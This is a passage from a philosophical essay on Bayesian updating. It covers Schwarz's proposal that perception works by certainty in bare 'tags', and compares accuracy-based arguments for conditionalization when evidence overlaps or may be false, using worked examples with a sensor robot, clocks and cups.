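new(Eᵢ) = π(S | Eᵢ) · old(Eᵢ) / Σⱼ π(S | Eⱼ) · old(Eⱼ)

In the cube case, the signal is equally likely in both states under π, so the robot's credence stays at 0.9. But the robot can't discover that the sensor model is wrong, because it has no credences about the model.

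Schwarz's third design therefore makes the sensor model part of the robot's credences. The robot now has credences about which signals it will receive as well as about the world, and π(S | Eᵢ) becomes its own credence in S given Eᵢ, which experience can change. Suppose the corridor robot thinks its sensor's false-alarm rate is either 10% or 30%, with credence 0.5 in each, so it expects a false alarm on a clear stretch with probability 0.2. It then gets a false alarm on a stretch it knows to be clear. Its credence in the 30% rate rises to 0.75, and it now expects a false alarm on the next clear stretch with probability 0.25.

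After this change, the right-hand side of the formula is the robot's old credence in Eᵢ given S, so the robot now simply conditionalizes on the signal.

### Why bare tags are enough

Schwarz argues that this doesn't require a mushroom-hunting robot to have opinions about voltages in its own wiring. The calculation needs a separate database entry for each signal and a measure of how probable that entry was in each state of the world, but it doesn't need a description of the signal. The entries could be tags such as "A", "B" and "C", as long as the hardware always makes the robot certain of the same tag in response to the same signal.

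If engineers fitted photoreceptors that produced different voltages, they could connect the new voltages to the old tags and leave the database unchanged. They could also teach the robot electrochemistry. Its credences about voltages would then have no logical connection to its credences about tags, and it could be certain of tag A while unsure of the voltage on its wire.

Each possibility in the extended probability space is a pair ⟨w, i⟩, where w is a possible world and i is a tag. A proposition is any set of these pairs. Schwarz calls a proposition *real* if it depends only on the world, as "the cloth is green" does, and *imaginary* if it depends only on the tag. He borrows the names from real and imaginary numbers. "The cloth is green and the tag is A" depends on both the world and the tag. When a signal arrives, the robot deletes every pair whose tag differs from the signal's and rescales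 the probabilities of the rest.

Every world can occur with every tag, so no tag logically implies anything about the world. Only the robot's credences connect them.

### Two looks, with numbers

The robot looks at a tablecloth in a dim room. It starts with credence 1/3 in each of red, green and blue. Its credence that it will get tag A is 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. Multiplying these credences gives its credence in each combination of color and tag A.

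| | Tag A | Any other tag |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/24 | 7/24 |
| Green | 2/24 | 6/24 |
| Blue | 1/24 | 7/24 |

When the signal for tag A arrives, the right-hand column drops to zero. The left-hand column sums to 4/24, so the new credences are 1/4 for red, 1/2 for green and 1/4 for blue.

The robot looks again from the same spot. Because it has just received tag A, it expects A again whatever the colour of the cloth. Schwarz gives no figures for this step, but suppose its credence in a second A is 0.95 if the cloth is green and 0.94 otherwise. The second look then raises its credence in green from 0.5 to about 0.503.

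A robot that reached the same credences by asking a waiter hasn't looked yet, so its credence in tag A is still 1/4 for green and 1/8 for the other colours. Its first look raises its credence in green to 2/3. The two robots respond differently because they had different credences about which tag would come next. Credences that concerned only the world left this information out.

The two looks needn't be identical. In *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, an earlier blog post, Schwarz imagines that a cat comes out from under the table before the second look. The signal is different, so the robot gets a new tag, but its opinion about the cloth should still hardly change. It won't change much if the robot considers the new tag about equally probable for each colour, given that A came first.

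### Jeffrey's rule reappears

Someone who could inspect only the robot's credences in real propositions would see them change from 1/3 each to 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, with no new certainties. Such a change looks like an update by Jeffrey's rule and usually is one.

Jeffrey's rule applies when some partition of real propositions screens off the tag. This means that, given any member of the partition, learning the tag would not change the robot's credence in any other real proposition. Suppose the colours screen off the tag, and the robot's credence that the cloth will sell is 0.6 given green, 0.4 given blue and 0.2 given red. Its credence in a sale then rises from 0.4 to 0.45, whether it conditionalizes on tag A or applies Jeffrey's rule to its new credences in the colours. If the colours don't screen off the tag, some finer partition will, as long as there are finitely many worlds.

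Jeffrey didn't say where the new credences in the partition should come from. In Schwarz's model, the new credence in each member of the partition is the robot's old credence in that member given the tag.

### Keeping track of time

The model needs one more component to cover a robot that moves. Suppose the robot is rolling towards a wall and gets a signal that indicates a distance of five metres, then another that indicates four. It shouldn't conclude that the wall is at both distances, or that the first signal was wrong.

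A formal difficulty also arises if each possibility contains only one tag. Learning tag A then deletes every pair with tag B, so the robot has no way to respond when the signal for B arrives.

Schwarz therefore adds a time index to each possibility, with 0 for now, −1 for one moment ago and so on. The robot conditionalizes on "A now". At the next moment, it converts this into "A one moment ago" and then conditionalizes on "B now". The model needs the conversion as a separate rule for updating beliefs as time passes, in addition to conditionalization, because "A now" loses its credence of 1.

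### True about what?

The corridor robot's designer had four candidates for the proposition the robot should become certain of when its memory holds a 1, ranging from "there is an obstacle" to "the memory holds a 1". A tag is a fifth candidate. If the designer gives the tag the same probabilities as "the memory holds a 1", the robot again ends up with credence 0.477 that there is an obstacle, but without becoming certain of anything about its hardware.

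Conditionalization still makes the robot permanently certain that it received the tag. Permanent certainty was dangerous for "the sensor sent a 1" because the sensor might not have sent one. On Schwarz's view, tag A doesn't distinguish one way the world could be from another, so the robot can't be wrong about the world by being certain of it. If a technician reports that the register was stuck, the robot can remain certain of the tag and change what it infers from it, provided it had considered a stuck register possible.

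The tags store the robot's dispositions to update. In the tablecloth example, "green and A" has twice the credence of "red and A", so the signal for A would leave the robot twice as confident in green as in red. Schwarz sees no need to assign truth values to entries that store such dispositions.

One could still call tag A true whenever its signal arrives. The robot would then have accurate beliefs about its own electrochemistry without recognizing them as such. Schwarz prefers to treat belief as an attitude towards ways the world might be, but he sounded more flexible in replying to a reader of his blog. The reader defended the infallibility of experience by arguing that deception requires a mismatch between an experience and what it represents, so nobody can be deceived about the experience alone. Schwarz replied that the challenge is to explain what "the experience" is. It is plausibly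 a neurochemical event, but people don't become certain of neurochemical details when they open their eyes. He suggested that imaginary propositions could be primitive ways of picking out experiences without describing them. If so, the tags are about experiences, and entering the wrong one would be a false belief as well as a malfunction.

The view also gives an unusual reply to Wilfrid Sellars, who argued that an experience without conceptual content cannot be a premise for a belief. Schwarz agrees that tags aren't premises, but says that conditionalization isn't an inference from premises and that a perceiver needs no words or concepts for the tags.

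### Is this still belief?

Having a belief normally means taking the world to be a certain way, and a credence of 1 in tag A doesn't involve that. Schwarz largely accepts this and suggests reserving "degree of belief" for credences in real propositions, treating other credences as part of the mechanism that updates those beliefs. An agent's beliefs then don't follow conditionalization, although the larger system that contains them does.

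Mixed propositions make it harder to keep the two apart. What would it mean to be 70% confident that *either the cloth is green or tag A*? *Modal Inertness and the Zombie Argument* (Haze, 2023) compares this to the Frege–Geach problem in ethics. Some philosophers think that "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval instead of describing a fact, so they have to explain what those words contribute to a longer sentence such as "if stealing is wrong, so is helping someone to steal".

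Haze reports a solution that Schwarz suggested. Each pair of a world and a tag determines the answer to every real and every imaginary question, which is enough for the robot to calculate with. For example, "green or A" holds at a pair if the world has a green cloth or the tag is A. To recover truth at a world, we can count a sentence as true there if it holds at some pair containing that world. But since every world occurs with every tag, "tag A" and "not tag A" are then both true at every world, while their conjunction is false. This notion therefore differs from ordinary truth, which supports Schwarz's decision not to call these credences beliefs.

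### Where the links come from

The robot learned about the cloth only because it started out considering tag A more probable for green cloth than for red. If it had considered the tag equally probable for every colour, its credences would have stayed at 1/3. Suppose instead that it thought A might be a sign of either green or red, and treated those two colours alike in every other respect. It could then learn that A goes with one of them, but it could never learn which from further tags alone.

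Schwarz says that the formal model doesn't guarantee sensible results. A robot could initially expect "A now" if the cloth is red and "A in a moment" if it is blue. Two identical looks would then make it confident first of red and then of blue. With strange enough priors, a chemist could treat the sight of red litmus paper as strong evidence that the paper is blue, or that Johannes Kepler poisoned Tycho Brahe. Learning can improve the links between tags and the world, but it must start from a prior, so Schwarz thinks there must be substantive limits on which priors are reasonable.

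He considers three sources for these limits without choosing between them. They might be basic norms with no further explanation. They might be part of what makes a brain state a belief about red things, if such a belief must normally result from seeing red things. Or they might come from reliable connections in the world, so that if the objective chance of a red surface given a signal is 0.9, an agent is justified in having credence 0.9 in a red surface given the corresponding tag.

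Schwarz (2025) argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that some bias in the priors is unavoidable. Given evidence E, a hypothesis H is more probable than not-H only if "E and H" has a higher prior probability than "E and not-H". Anyone who thinks evidence can favour a conclusion without proving it must therefore start out biased against the cases where that evidence misleads.

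This shows that the need for priors isn't peculiar to tags, but the right probabilities are harder to find for tags. An engineer can work out from a statement like "the sensor signalled" what to measure to find them, whereas a bare tag gives no such guidance to the agent that has it. The robot's designer can get round this by looking up which signal produces the tag and testing the sensor. Evolution may have done something similar for people, though that would better explain why their priors work than why they are entitled to them.

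### Entering the wrong tag

Suppose the signal for tag A arrives, but a fault makes the software conditionalize on B instead. In *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, Schwarz accepts that an agent's new beliefs might not be perfectly sensitive to the state of its own sensor. Does his model still depend on the robot detecting something infallibly?

The designer can avoid this by defining the signal as whatever event finally sets the tag. The probabilities then account for all the earlier noise. For the corridor robot, the cable and copying faults lower the probability of tag A from 0.9 to about 0.891 when there is an obstacle, and raise it from 0.1 to about 0.109 when there is none. A flipped bit is now one of the ways the robot can come to have tag A, rather than an error in the tag.

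Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, describe a case that suits this approach. Someone glances at an unmarked clock face whose pointer is equally likely to be in any of twelve positions. Her best guess is equally likely to be the true position, the one before it or the one after it. If we treat each possible guess as a tag, a guess of 2 should leave her with credence 1/3 in each of 1, 2 and 3. Isaacs and Russell prove that planning to update this way has the highest expected accuracy in their model of the case. Schwarz admits that he has no such proof for his own model in general.

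The designer still has to anticipate the faults. A fault can also occur after the tag is set. If a stray particle changes the stored record from "A one moment ago" to "B one moment ago", the robot will treat B as certain and calculate correctly from it. The robot can doubt the record only if its real propositions include claims about its own memory, and then it needs a tag for whatever it reads there. So tags let a robot avoid false certainties about its input, but a fault can still give it badly wrong credences about the corridor.

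### Why a physical robot might doubt physics

The robot's database doesn't have to mark which propositions are real and which are imaginary, so reality could seem to the robot to have an extra dimension. Through perception, the robot would seem to learn its position on that dimension with certainty, and everything else only with probability. No amount of physical information would determine that position, because every tag is compatible with every world. If the robot reflected on this philosophically, it might conclude that its experiences have special properties that physics leaves out. It would be wrong, since the robot and everything around it are physical.

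Schwarz (2019), in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, proposes that the human brain faces much the same problem as the robot, on a larger scale. An eye with 1,000 by 1,000 receptors, each able to distinguish ten kinds of light, would have 10^1,000,000 possible patterns, far too many to store a separate credence for each. He suggests that the visual system first summarizes the pattern in terms of edges, shapes and colours, and that something like a tag then records the summary. Clark, Friston and Wilkinson (2019), in *Bayesing Qualia*, defend a related account in which the brain comes to treat some of its intermediate inferences as especially certain.

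Schwarz uses the idea to explain several puzzles about experience. Someone reading at a desk can apparently rule out that she is having the experience of an ordinary day's skiing. If experiences are brain states, it seems that she can rule out being in certain brain states merely by being in another. David Lewis, who believed that everything is physical, objected that "making discoveries in neurophysiology is not so easy", and concluded that people can't exclude possibilities in this way. On Schwarz's account they can, because when the reader imagines skiing, what she imagines includes a skiing tag that is incompatible with the tag she has now. She can therefore exclude it without any information about her neurons.

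Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary works similarly. Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. If someone shows her a red chip without naming its colour, she becomes certain of a tag she has never had before, and this certainty seems to her like a new fact. She may still not know which brain state from her textbooks she is in, because her physical knowledge doesn't include which tag goes with which state.

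The model also accounts for the opposing intuition that it would be very strange if burning a finger felt like looking at a red flower. This combination is possible in the extended space, but its prior must be very low, because perception would be useless if any tag were as likely to go with one event as with another.

Schwarz doesn't think this makes pain an illusion. Someone who burns her finger and says "I am in pain" is following the rules of her language, and if pressed, Schwarz would call the statement true. In a stricter sense, he considers it neither "genuinely true" nor "genuinely false", because it doesn't represent the physical world as being a certain way. In a blog post about *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, he writes that nobody should give all imaginary propositions credence 0, even if nothing in the world makes them true, because that would break the system that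 updates their beliefs. A commenter objected that mathematical truths don't depend on the physical world either, yet many people regard them as genuine. The objection seems fair, and Schwarz would need a narrower test for genuine truth to answer it.

Chalmers (2018) raises a difficulty for explanations of this type. People also know their own beliefs without inference, but the belief that Paris is the capital of France doesn't seem mysteriously non-physical. Schwarz can reply that the mystery comes from the extra dimension used for sensory input, which an ordinary belief about Paris doesn't need. Chalmers allows that a similar contrast might help if experiences seem to involve simple qualities, but he notes that many philosophers now reject that description of experience.

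His other difficulty is that people readily accept that the colours of objects are illusory but strongly resist the same claim about their own experiences. Schwarz's model suggests a reason for this too. A claim about an object's colour is a real proposition, so a person normally has a credence below 1 in it and can give it up. But her experience corresponds to a tag with credence 1, and becoming convinced of Schwarz's theory wouldn't lower that credence.

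## When is it rational to update as if an input were certain?

Schwarz's tags let a robot be certain of something that cannot misdescribe the corridor. Most reasoning systems instead use ordinary observation propositions, such as "the sensor signalled", which can be false. Becoming certain of such a proposition could still be a good policy, even for an agent that will sometimes be wrong. The best-known defence of this policy compares ways of updating by how accurate an agent can expect each to make its credences.

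### The plan with the smallest expected error

Squared error is one way to measure how far a credence is from the truth. A credence of x in a claim has an error of (1 − x)² if the claim is true and x² if it is false. Someone with credence 0.9 in rain has an error of 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it doesn't.

Suppose an agent has credence p in a claim and wonders whether some other credence x would do better. The error it should expect from x is

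p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

The last term is zero only when x equals p, so the agent expects its own credence to have a smaller error than any other. Philosophers call such a measure strictly proper.

The robot in the corridor could respond to its sensor in several ways.

| Plan | Credence in an obstacle after a signal | After silence | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the sensor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
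| Become certain of whatever the sensor indicates | 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Conditionalize on the signal or the silence | 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.055 |

A robot that becomes certain of whatever its sensor indicates makes 100 mistakes in every 1,000 stretches, 90 from false alarms and 10 from missed obstacles. Each mistake has the maximum error of 1, so the robot's average error is 0.1, which is worse than if it ignored the sensor. Conditionalizing reduces the average error to 0.055. The error is 0.25 at every signal, and signals arrive 18% of the time, so they contribute 0.045. Stretches without a signal contribute the other 0.010.

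Greaves and Wallace (2006) prove the general result in *Justifying conditionalization*. Under any strictly proper measure of accuracy, an agent choosing how to respond to each proposition it might learn should expect conditionalization to bring it closest to the truth.

1. Sort the possibilities into groups according to what the agent would learn in each.
2. Take the group in which it would learn E. Its old credences in these possibilities stand in the same ratios as its old credences given E.
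3. Since the measure is strictly proper, the new credences with the smallest expected error in this group are the old credences given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* works through this step.
4. A plan that is best in every group is best overall.

The same addition applies to decisions. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) explains that an agent that plans to conditionalize expects its later choices to be at least as good as under any other plan.

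The theorem has three premises about the agent's situation:

- The propositions it might learn form a partition.
- It learns a proposition only if that proposition is true.
- It can carry out its plan.

Partition and truth together guarantee that the agent learns E in exactly the possibilities where E is true. If it learned a different member of the partition in one of those possibilities, two members would be true at once. Without this guarantee, the credences that are best where E is true may not be best where the agent *learns* E. If the agent cannot carry out its plan, it may not end up with the credences the proof shows to be best.

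Greaves and Wallace also have to exclude the plan of giving credence 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood, because nobody can follow it, even though no plan is more accurate. They therefore require a plan to assign the same credences in all situations where the agent learns the same thing.

The robot that conditionalizes on "there is an obstacle" at every signal violates the truth premise half the time, so the theorem doesn't support that policy. "The sensor signalled" and "the sensor stayed silent" form a partition, and if nothing goes wrong between the sensor and the software, the robot learns each only when it is true. Under those conditions, the robot's most accurate plan includes becoming certain about whether the sensor signalled. Philosophers have questioned all three premises.

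### Observations that overlap

In this debate, an agent's total evidence is the strongest proposition that it has become rational for the agent to be certain of. Evidence internalists think total evidence always includes the fact that it is the agent's total evidence. Evidence externalists think total evidence can leave out this fact.

Timothy Williamson supports externalism with the example of someone glancing at an unmarked clock from a distance. The example relies on limits of discrimination similar to those in his argument about feeling cold. In the version in Schultheis's *Accurate Updating*, if the time is 4:05, the person learns that it is between 4:04 and 4:06, and if the time is 4:06, the person learns that it is between 4:05 and 4:07. Both propositions are true at 4:05 and at 4:06, so the propositions the person might learn don't form a partition.

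Suppose someone glances at a clock at 4:05 and learns only that the time is between 4:04 and 4:06. If she could tell that this was her total evidence, she could infer that it was 4:05, because a glance at any other time would have given her different evidence. She would then know the time to the minute, and her eyesight isn't good enough for that. So she can't tell from her evidence exactly what that evidence is. This argument assumes that she knows how limited her eyesight is. Bernhard Salow and Robert Stalnaker avoid its conclusion by denying that she knows this at the edges of the interval.

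The connection between overlap and externalism doesn't depend on clocks. Suppose an agent's total evidence might be E or might be F, and E and F could both be true. In a possibility where both are true, at most one of them is the agent's total evidence. Say it isn't F. Then when the agent's total evidence is F, it cannot rule out that its evidence is something else, because F is compatible with that possibility. Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, shows that internalism is equivalent to the claim that the propositions an agent might learn always form a partition.

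A designer can accidentally pair inputs with propositions that overlap. Suppose a rangefinder is accurate to within a metre, and the designer pairs a reading of 5 with "the obstacle is between 4 and 6 metres away" and a reading of 6 with "the obstacle is between 5 and 7 metres away". Both propositions are true if the obstacle is 5.5 metres away. The designer can restore the partition by pairing each reading with a proposition about the reading itself, such as "the reading was 5", because a single reading cannot be both 5 and 6.

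Internalists say that people can restore it in much the same way. In Gallow's example, Bonnie hides a ball under one of three cups and shuffles them. Her opponent will try to peek under the nearest cup, but he doesn't know in advance which cup that will be or whether he will succeed. He might see the ball, see that the cup is empty, or see nothing. The propositions "cup 1 is empty" and "cup 2 is empty" overlap, because both are true if the ball is under cup 3.

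The internalist replies that the player also learns how his own credences have changed. If he becomes certain that cup 1 is empty, he notices this, and he knows he hasn't become certain that cup 2 is empty. Once he includes this evidence, only one of the complete descriptions of what he has learned can be true.

Leaving out the player's introspective evidence has strange results here. Suppose each of the seven outcomes was equally likely, and the player looks under cup 1 and finds it empty. If he conditionalizes only on "cup 1 is empty", his credence that he has just seen the ball somewhere will be 12/28, or about 43%. Gallow accepts that most externalists would grant the player some introspective evidence in such a simple case, and uses the case as a model for harder ones like the clock. A robot could get the equivalent of introspection by logging each proposition it updates on, although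 a fault could alter the log too.

*Evidential externalism and evidence of irrationality*, a post on Wolfgang Schwarz's blog, gives a reason to expect a system's possible evidence to form a partition if the system responds reliably to the world. Suppose a system always adopts one set of credences when E is true and a different set when F is true. It can't adopt both sets when E and F are both true, so it must respond in some definite way to each combination of E and F. Those combinations form a partition, and it seems natural to treat the combination that holds as the system's evidence. Overlapping evidence would then suggest that the system doesn't respond reliably to its evidence. According to the post, the argument isn't conclusive, since an agent might respond perfectly and yet not know what it has come to believe.

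### Raising a credence whatever happens

Salow found that an agent that conditionalizes on overlapping evidence can arrange to mislead itself. Suppose someone wants to believe he is popular and has credence 1/3 that he is. He asks a friend who knows the truth to hide a ball under cup 2 if he is popular, and otherwise to toss a coin to decide whether to hide it under cup 1 or cup 3. The friend then shows him an empty cup, but never cup 2.

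If he sees that cup 1 is empty and conditionalizes on "the ball is not under cup 1", his credence in cup 2 rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The same happens if he sees that cup 3 is empty. He therefore knows beforehand that he will become more confident that he is popular, whether he is or not. Each repetition doubles his odds, so his credence goes from 1/2 to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9, and after ten rounds it is above 0.998.

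He has left out how the friend chose which cup to show. If the ball is under cup 3, the friend has to show cup 1. If it is under cup 2, the friend can show cup 1 or cup 3, and we suppose the choice is random. The probability that the ball is under cup 2 and the friend shows cup 1 is then 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The probability that it is under cup 3 and the friend shows cup 1 is 1/3. The friend therefore shows cup 1 with probability 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2, and when that happens, the probability that the ball is under cup 2 is (1/6) / (1/2), which is still 1/3.

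Anyone who knows which cup he was shown can do this calculation, so the trick requires evidence that includes "cup 1 is empty" but not "I was shown cup 1". Externalists think such evidence is possible. Salow concludes that externalism is false, and Gallow concludes that externalists should give up conditionalization. A robot's designer can learn from the case without settling this dispute. If a map server reports only empty bays to the robot, and never reports on bay 2, the robot should conditionalize on having received the report and not just on its content.

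Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's example concerns a different fault. A woman is waiting for someone to come through a door. If her friend comes in, the woman will certainly recognize her, but she may also mistake a stranger for her friend. On an externalist view, her evidence when her friend arrives is that her friend has arrived, but when she mistakes a stranger for her friend, her evidence leaves open who it is. Schwarz reports that her best plan is to have credence 2/3 that it is her friend when she seems to recognize her, and otherwise to be certain that it is a stranger.

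The figure of 2/3 follows if the friend and a stranger are equally likely to arrive, and she always recognizes her friend but mistakes half of all strangers for her friend. In 100 arrivals, she recognizes her friend 50 times and mistakes a stranger for her friend 25 times, so she is right in 50 of the 75 cases in which she seems to recognize her friend. In the other 25 cases, she recognizes no one and the visitor is a stranger.

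This plan has an expected squared error of about 0.167. If she instead tries to conditionalize on her externalist evidence, she becomes certain whenever she seems to recognize her friend and otherwise stays at 1/2. Her expected squared error is then 0.3125, worse than the 0.25 she would get by keeping her eyes shut.

The woman can't follow one policy for friends and another for strangers she mistakes for friends, because her response is the same in both cases. This holds even if, as an externalist could insist, when the friend really has arrived, she knows it and may be certain. The robot's designer has the same difficulty. Even if a signal from a real obstacle deserves credence 1 and a false alarm doesn't, the software can respond only to the signal.

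### Conditioning on what the evidence is

Matthias Hild in the 1990s and Miriam Schoenfield in 2017 proposed that an agent should conditionalize on a description of its evidence:

new credence in A = old credence in A, given that the agent's total evidence is E

An agent has exactly one body of total evidence at a time, so these descriptions form a partition even when the propositions they describe overlap. Schoenfield shows that the rule has the best expected accuracy whenever the agent learns only truths. The rule also defeats Salow's trick, because the man then updates on the fact that he was shown cup 1, and his credence stays at 1/3.

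For the person looking at the clock, Schoenfield's rule restores the partition but requires something she can't do. If it is 4:05, her total evidence is "between 4:04 and 4:06". She would have that evidence only at 4:05, so under the rule she should become certain that it is 4:05, even though the example assumes she can't tell this by looking.

*Just as Planned* (Zendejas Medina 2023) argues that a person doesn't have to carry out a plan if she hasn't learned that its condition holds. Suppose a poker player decides, before the next card, to raise the bet if she has the best hand. The card gives her the best hand, but she can't see her opponents' cards and has good reason to think one of them is ahead. She can rationally decline to raise, because she hasn't learned that she has the best hand. Similarly, someone can learn E without learning that E is her total evidence. She is then required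 to follow a plan for what to believe *if E is true*, but not a plan for what to believe *if her total evidence is E*.

Among plans with the condition "if E is true", conditionalizing on E has the highest expected accuracy. This follows from strict propriety and doesn't require a partition, because the comparison is between responses to one proposition at a time. Zendejas Medina also gives a betting version for readers who doubt that accuracy is what makes a credence rational. On this account, the person who glances at the clock at 4:05 should spread her credence from 4:04 to 4:06.

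The defence explains why an externalist might be right to conditionalize, but it doesn't remove Salow's problem. If the man's total evidence is only that cup 1 is empty, conditionalizing on it still raises his credence from 1/3 to 1/2. Zendejas Medina also takes for granted what the agent has learned. If the robot has learned that its sensor sent a 1, it should become certain of that, but the argument doesn't determine whether the robot learns this or something weaker when it receives a signal.

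### Planning for slips

Gallow builds the possibility of error into the plan. He imagines someone in a windowless room with a television screen and four buttons arranged in a circle. The screen shows a number from 1 to 4, and she tries to press the matching button. Each button changes her credences, which appear on a display outside the room. Her hands shake, so she sometimes hits the next button along, and she can't tell when she has.

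What should button 2 do? If it made her certain that the screen showed 2, she would be certain of a falsehood whenever she pressed it by mistake. Gallow's answer allows for how often that happens:

new(A) = Σ_f old(A | the screen showed f) · old(the screen showed f | she pressed this button)

Suppose the number on the screen is the position of the hand on a simplified clock, all four positions are equally likely, and she presses the correct button 80% of the time and each neighbouring one 10% of the time. If she presses button 2, her credence should be 0.8 that the hand is at 2, and 0.1 for each of 1 and 3. She should be only 66% confident that she pressed button 2. She can be certain only that the hand isn't at 4.

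Gallow proves that no other plan that allows for these slips has better expected accuracy. The rule also makes her current credence in any claim equal the average credence she expects to have later, so she can't use it to play Salow's trick on herself. If she is certain that she never slips, the rule reduces to Schoenfield's.

This update has the same form as Jeffrey conditionalization, with the possible numbers on the screen as the partition. The agent gets the new credences that Jeffrey's rule requires from its own estimate of how often it makes mistakes. This answers the input problem for an agent with a good model of its errors, but it helps much less if someone hears a voice and can't say how often such voices have misled her.

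Schultheis distinguishes *following* a rule from *adopting* it. Someone who adopts conditionalization may fail to follow it if, at 4:05, she mistakenly takes her evidence to be "between 4:05 and 4:07" and conditionalizes on that. Schoenfield compares agents who successfully follow their rules, so an externalist can say that her result doesn't apply to people who may mistake their evidence.

But Schultheis shows that a small chance of misidentifying one's evidence doesn't make conditionalization the best rule. She proposes conditionalizing instead on the claim that one's evidence is what one takes it to be and that one has identified it correctly. If an agent is certain that it will identify its evidence correctly, this is Schoenfield's rule, which has lower expected error than conditionalization wherever the two differ. Expected error changes smoothly as the agent's confidence falls, so Schultheis's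 rule must still be better when the agent is only very confident.

In the example of the friend at the door, suppose the woman now identifies her evidence correctly 80% of the time, whoever arrives. Under squared error, the expected error is 0.225 for conditionalizing on what she takes her evidence to be and 0.2 for Schultheis's alternative. The two are equal at 75% reliability, and conditionalization does better below that. At 80%, Gallow's update gives credences of 0.8 and 0.2 and an expected error of 0.16, which is lower than both.

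Schultheis objects that the accuracy argument for an update like Gallow's assumes the agent makes no mistakes about its own guess, and an externalist has no reason to grant that either. The objection is strong against a person who has to work out what she has guessed before she can respond to it, but weaker against a machine in which a stored bit triggers the update without the software first identifying the bit.

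### Updating without evidence

Isaacs and Russell drop the idea that something must serve as evidence. They ask how an agent whose responses to the world are imperfect in a given way can update most accurately. As Schwarz explains their framework, an update rule assigns credences to every possible world, and an agent that plans to follow a rule applies it to its best guess about which world is actual. When the world fully determines the guess, the best plan is to conditionalize on the set of worlds in which the agent would make that guess.

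Schwarz agrees that talk of evidence may be unhelpful in such cases, but he finds the guesses artificial. Conditionalizing on a signal doesn't normally involve guessing which world is actual, and he sees no reason why every available way of updating should amount to applying some rule to the same guess. He admits he has no better general account of which updates are available to an agent with imperfect sensors.

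These proposals give different results for the robot whose cable flips 1% of bits and whose software miscopies 0.1%. Suppose its memory holds a 1 and it is trying to learn what the sensor sent.

| Update | Credence that the sensor sent a 1 | Credence that the memory holds a 1 | Credence in an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenfield's rule, applied as if the memory were always right | 1 | 0.989 | 0.5 |
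| Schultheis's alternative | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gallow's update | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.477 |
| Conditionalizing on the state that triggered the update, as Isaacs and Russell's result recommends | 0.952 | 1 | 0.477 |

Gallow's update and Isaacs and Russell's give the same results about the corridor and differ only about the robot's own memory. The person in Gallow's windowless room can't see which button she has pressed, so it would be odd for her to plan to be certain of which one it was. But a designer can wire the software so that a 1 in memory produces certainty that the memory holds a 1. As long as the software reads its memory correctly, that certainty satisfies all three of Greaves and Wallace's premises. The memory holds either a 1 or a 0, the update for a 1 happens only when the memory holds a 1, and the wiring carries out the plan.

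### Certain of something false

Under Schoenfield's rule in the table, the robot will sometimes be certain that its sensor sent a 1 when it sent a 0. Michael Rescorla pointed out in 2020 that the standard arguments for conditionalization don't cover such cases, because they assume that agents become certain only of truths.

*An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization* (Staffel and De Bona, 2023) shows how the usual Dutch book fails. An agent has credence 0.8 in E and 0.4 in "X and E", so its credence in X given E is 0.5. It plans to have credence 0.4 in X if it becomes certain of E. A bookmaker offers it these bets, with amounts here in dollars.

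- It pays $40 for a ticket worth $100 if X and E are both true.
- It pays $8 for a ticket worth $40 if E is false.
- If it becomes certain of E, it sells a ticket worth $100 if X is true for $40.

If E is true, the two tickets on X cancel out and the agent loses $8. But the loss is no longer guaranteed if the agent can become certain of E when E is false. In that case, if X is also false, the agent keeps the $40 from the last sale and ends up $32 ahead.

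Rescorla solves this by cancelling the last sale if E turns out to be false. An agent certain of E doesn't mind this condition, since it thinks there is no chance of a cancellation. It now loses $8 in every case, whether what it learned was true or not. Staffel and De Bona prefer this to ignoring the possibilities the agent has ruled out. An agent may know that some of its certainties will be false, and want a policy that makes sense in those cases too.

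Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, reaches the same conclusion from a more general principle. An agent's present credences should be a weighted average of the credences it might have later. If they aren't, there is some alternative set of present and future credences that would be more accurate in total however things turn out. Suppose the agent will become certain of exactly one of E₁ to Eₙ, no two of which can be true together. Only the future in which it becomes certain of Eⱼ gives Eⱼ any credence, and it gives it credence 1, so the weight on that future must be the agent's present credence in Eⱼ. It follows that

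old(X and Eⱼ) = old(Eⱼ) · newⱼ(X)

Dividing by old(Eⱼ) gives conditionalization, and the derivation never assumes that Eⱼ is true when the agent becomes certain of it.

This result is limited, because a robot can satisfy Pettigrew's principle and still update badly. The earlier robot, which conditionalizes on "there is an obstacle" at every signal and on "there is no obstacle" at every silence, satisfies the principle because its present credence of 0.1 is a weighted average of 1 and 0, with a weight of 0.1 on the 1. But signals arrive 18% of the time, and the principle doesn't require the weights to match how often each future occurs. The robot's expected error is 0.100, which is worse than that of a robot that ignores its sensor.

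Rescorla and Pettigrew show how an agent should adjust its other credences once it has become certain of something. If a cable fault makes the robot certain that the sensor sent a 1, the robot should still change its credence that there is an obstacle to 0.5, not 0.7. Rescorla accepts that whether the robot should have become certain is a separate question.

### When the sensor model is wrong

Expected accuracy is the agent's own estimate of its accuracy, so an agent can satisfy every premise of the theorem, conditionalize, and still end up less accurate than if it had ignored the signals. Suppose the sensor's real rate of false alarms is 40%, but the robot still believes it is 10%. The robot expects an average squared error of 0.055 if it conditionalizes on the signals. Its actual average will be about 0.122, compared with 0.090 if it ignored the sensor.

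In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor proposes a standard that this robot would fail. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs in relevantly similar situations, even if the believer can't tell that it does. Beddor extends this to credences by replacing truth with average accuracy. A prior is justified only if it is accurate enough on average across the relevantly similar situations. For an updated credence to be justified, the process that produced it must meet the same standard.

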